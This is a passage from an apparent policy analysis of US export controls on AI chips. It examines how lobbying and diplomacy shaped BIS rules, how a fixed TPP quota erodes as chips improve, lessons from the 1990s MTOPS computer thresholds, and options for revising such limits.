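There is also good evidence that industry pressure changed the controls. The 2022 rule drew 43 relevant public comments, some of which pointed out that it measured chips by their "operations" without defining an operation. BIS agreed, and worked with a committee of industry and government experts to replace the measure with TPP. ABC News reported that complaints from technology companies and other countries also led the Commerce Department to drop the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS's official reasons echoed those complaints.

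The effect of pressure is harder to judge in the case of the H200. Jensen Huang personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Trump later loosened them, but he may have had other reasons.

Diplomacy clearly caused one reversal. Trade talks with China led BIS to suspend, until 10 November 2026, its rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms, according to Miller & Chevalier. The H200 decision may have been part of the same bargaining. When Trump announced it, he said he had informed China's president, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively", according to the statement quoted in Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips*. The statement shows that the two leaders discussed the sales, but it doesn't show whether the United States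 got anything in return.

The change of government in January 2025 explains why the quotas ended so soon, but few of the other changes. The Biden administration had already gone from licences to vetting to quotas in 27 months. The Trump administration tightened controls in April 2025, loosened them in January 2026 and tightened them again that November.

The November 2026 rule also followed a scandal. BIS released it four days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. According to MeriTalk, some US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, though investigators had reached no conclusion. The rule must have been in preparation for longer than four days, and National Law Review calls it "long-awaited". BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and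 directed it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The timing suggests that the scandal may have weakened the officials who were holding the rule back, but the official statement gives only circumvention as the reason.

There is little evidence that a growing number of applications caused the changes. The rise in applications up to 2023 could explain why BIS wanted notification and validation as alternatives to full reviews, but the officials didn't mention a backlog in their explanations above. Applications also fell in 2025, the year the United States gave up on quotas.

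### How a fixed limit ages

The Diffusion Rule's allowance of 790 million TPP per country covers far fewer chips with each new generation:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 19,750 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 5,640 |

Nvidia puts Rubin's training speed at 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, and multiplying that by 4 gives its TPP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that this is 3.5 times Blackwell's speed, which makes Blackwell's 10,000 trillion. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion for Rubin when it runs finished models. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud provider CUDO Compute, lists the 35,000 trillion figure as the one without sparsity, so it better matches the official definition. If BIS used the higher figure,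 the allowance would cover only 3,950 Rubins.

A country that filled its quota with Rubins would have the same TPP as one that filled the same quota with H100s, but it could not always do the same amount of work. At 16 bits, a Rubin performs about 4,000 trillion operations per second, four times as many as an H100, but uses almost nine times as much of the quota. A developer training at 16 bits would therefore get less than half as much computing from a quota of Rubins as from the same quota of H100s, though there would be no loss at 8 bits.

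The quota also shrinks relative to the largest data centres. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubins, so a country's whole quota would fill about 14% of one. BIS expected some of this growth. Its limits for validated companies lagged a year behind its estimates of the largest training clusters, and they imply that it expected those clusters to grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2026. A country's quota would have fallen from 42% of such a cluster to 16%.

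Even those estimates may have been low. Tom's Hardware reported that the March 2026 draft had a special category for companies that installed at least 200,000 GB300s in one country. That many chips would total 12 billion TPP, or 15 times a country's quota. Officials were planning for installations of this size only 14 months after they published the quotas.

### Four ways to fix the number

How fast a quota goes out of date depends on its unit. Suppose a country starts with a yearly quota worth 50,000 H100s, when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and the world total then triples every year. Buyers choose H100s in the first year, GB200s in the second and Rubins in the third. The growth rates are invented, and the quotas are in H100-equivalents:

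| Quota | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Share of world total in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips of any kind | 50,000 | 126,000 | 442,000 | 0.25% |
| 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.25% of the world total | 50,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 | 0.25% |
| An amount that doubles every year | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.11% |

A quota set as a number of chips loosens whenever a manufacturer launches a better chip, so Nvidia's release schedule would partly determine how strict the policy was. In this example, the quota ends up close to the one set as a share of the world total only because the hypothetical growth rate happens to match the improvement in chips.

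A fixed quota, measured in total processing performance (TPP), makes sense if a certain amount of compute is dangerous regardless of how much others have. Better algorithms still weaken it, because they get more out of the same compute. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, a quota set as a share of the world total fits better, but someone has to estimate that total every year, and smuggling and government secrecy make the estimate less reliable. A quota that rises on a schedule is the easiest to plan around, but it will be too tight or too loose if computing grows at a different rate than forecast.

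Under the Diffusion Rule, the gap between the fixed country allowance and the rising company limits would have widened every year, giving companies more reason to seek validation.

### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States has had to revise limits on computing power before. In 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers to control exports of high-performance computers. It measured the computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO describes the tiers as follows:

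- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed licences above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers above 2,000.
- Tier 4, including Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

These thresholds applied to each computer and set no quota, so a civilian buyer in China could import any number of machines below 7,000 MTOPS.

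Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. In 1997, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before each sale of a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Officials had 10 days to object, and if any agency did, the exporter needed a licence.

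GAO counted 938 notifications of planned computer sales between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials let 828 sales go ahead, objected to 101 and returned nine notifications as incomplete. The 101 sales then needed licences. Officials approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 buyers had previously received American computers without a licence. The system let nearly nine in ten sales proceed quickly and helped officials identify some buyers that exporters had missed or misjudged. A similar system could suit medium-sized chip orders, although 10 days is little time to investigate a front company.

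### The rising threshold

Computers improved so fast that the government kept raising the level at which civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a licence:

| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From August 2000, the same threshold applied to military and civilian buyers. According to GAO, the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold from 1993 to 2002.

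The president had to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. The General Accounting Office (GAO) repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. In 1999, it found that the report omitted the effect on security and discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead. In 2000, it found that the latest report mentioned 22 military uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172.

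The January 2002 increase had the weakest justification. It began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report predicted that ten companies would soon sell computers close to the new threshold, but GAO contacted them and found only one making such a machine. Commerce officials had not studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. The department insisted its review had been thorough but gave GAO no documents to support this.

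The officials still had a good reason to raise the threshold. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The 1996 limit would have required licences for many ordinary office machines. Buyers could also link small computers together. GAO reported in 2000 that clusters of readily available parts had reached 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence threshold was 28,000. The auditors criticised the government for showing, at most, that the old limit no longer worked, without assessing the drawbacks of raising it.

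In 2006, the United States replaced MTOPS, its measure of computer performance, with a new one and removed the section of its export rules on high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

A quota on chips avoids the clustering problem because it adds up everything a buyer has, but there can still be pressure to raise it. When the United States began to control AI chips in 2022, it meant to stop settling for a lead of only a couple of generations. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that this approach no longer suited the times, according to a public comment in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2023 rule. Yet in January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review to chips for China with a total processing performance of up to 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 at which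 controls begin. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, so the change is a milder version of what happened to computers.

### How should officials revise a limit?

Any limit on computing needs some way to change. The main options suit different purposes:

| Method | Predictability | Effect on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Companies know the date but not the result | Concentrates it before each review |
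| Automatic formula | High, if the data are public | Moves it to the choice of formula and data |
| Expiry date | Companies know when the limit ends but perhaps not what follows | Helps whoever benefits if nobody acts |
| Emergency power | Low | Leaves most companies to lobby afterwards |

Reviews work badly if they are slower than the technology. In August 2000 the president reported to Congress that exporters would have to notify officials only of sales above 28,000 MTOPS. The law imposed a 180-day wait, so the change took effect on 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, 2000). By then the government had announced another increase, and new notification rules replaced the 28,000 MTOPS level on 20 March, 22 days after it took effect (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001).

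A formula removes that delay. Under a Sandia National Laboratory proposal that GAO described in 2000, officials would identify every six months the American processors that had recently gone into mass production and set the licence threshold at a multiple of one processor's performance. Another proposal was to require licences only for computers powerful enough to join a public list of the world's top 500. The threshold would rise as the computers on the list improved, without anyone petitioning for it. Critics replied that sales data might be unreliable and that a sales formula ignored national security. Industry representatives also warned that designers could work around any particular benchmark.

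The ceiling on H200 sales to China is a formula too, but it is hard to predict because it relies on confidential sales figures. A formula based on published data would be better for buyers and give companies less to lobby about each year, although they would fight harder over it at the start.

Officials can simply extend a limit that has an expiry date, even though the date is meant to make them reconsider it. The law behind the computer controls expired on 20 August 1994, but an order the president had issued the day before kept it in force indefinitely, and officials were still using it five years later. It also matters what happens if nobody renews a limit. If a chip quota expired and left no limit, Nvidia would only have to persuade Congress to do nothing. If a ban took effect instead, Nvidia would have to win a renewal, while opponents of chip sales could wait.

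Emergency powers are useful because they let the government impose controls before buyers can prepare. BIS put the 2022 controls into effect before asking for comments. It said in 2023 that six months' notice would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment and parts. Companies complained of confusion, and one commenter said that BIS's own staff had seemed unprepared to explain the rule. BIS gave 30 days' notice of most of the 2023 changes. The November 2026 rule again took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments, and it includes a way to add more countries.

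The stockpiling argument against advance notice applies only to tighter limits. If officials announce that a quota will rise in six months, buyers will at worst delay their purchases. Officials could therefore use emergency powers to tighten a limit, with the change lapsing after a year unless they publicly confirm it. Before loosening a limit, they would give notice and written reasons. Between such changes, a formula could adjust the quota for ordinary growth. Companies would still lobby, but a private conversation with the president would be less likely to change the quota overnight.
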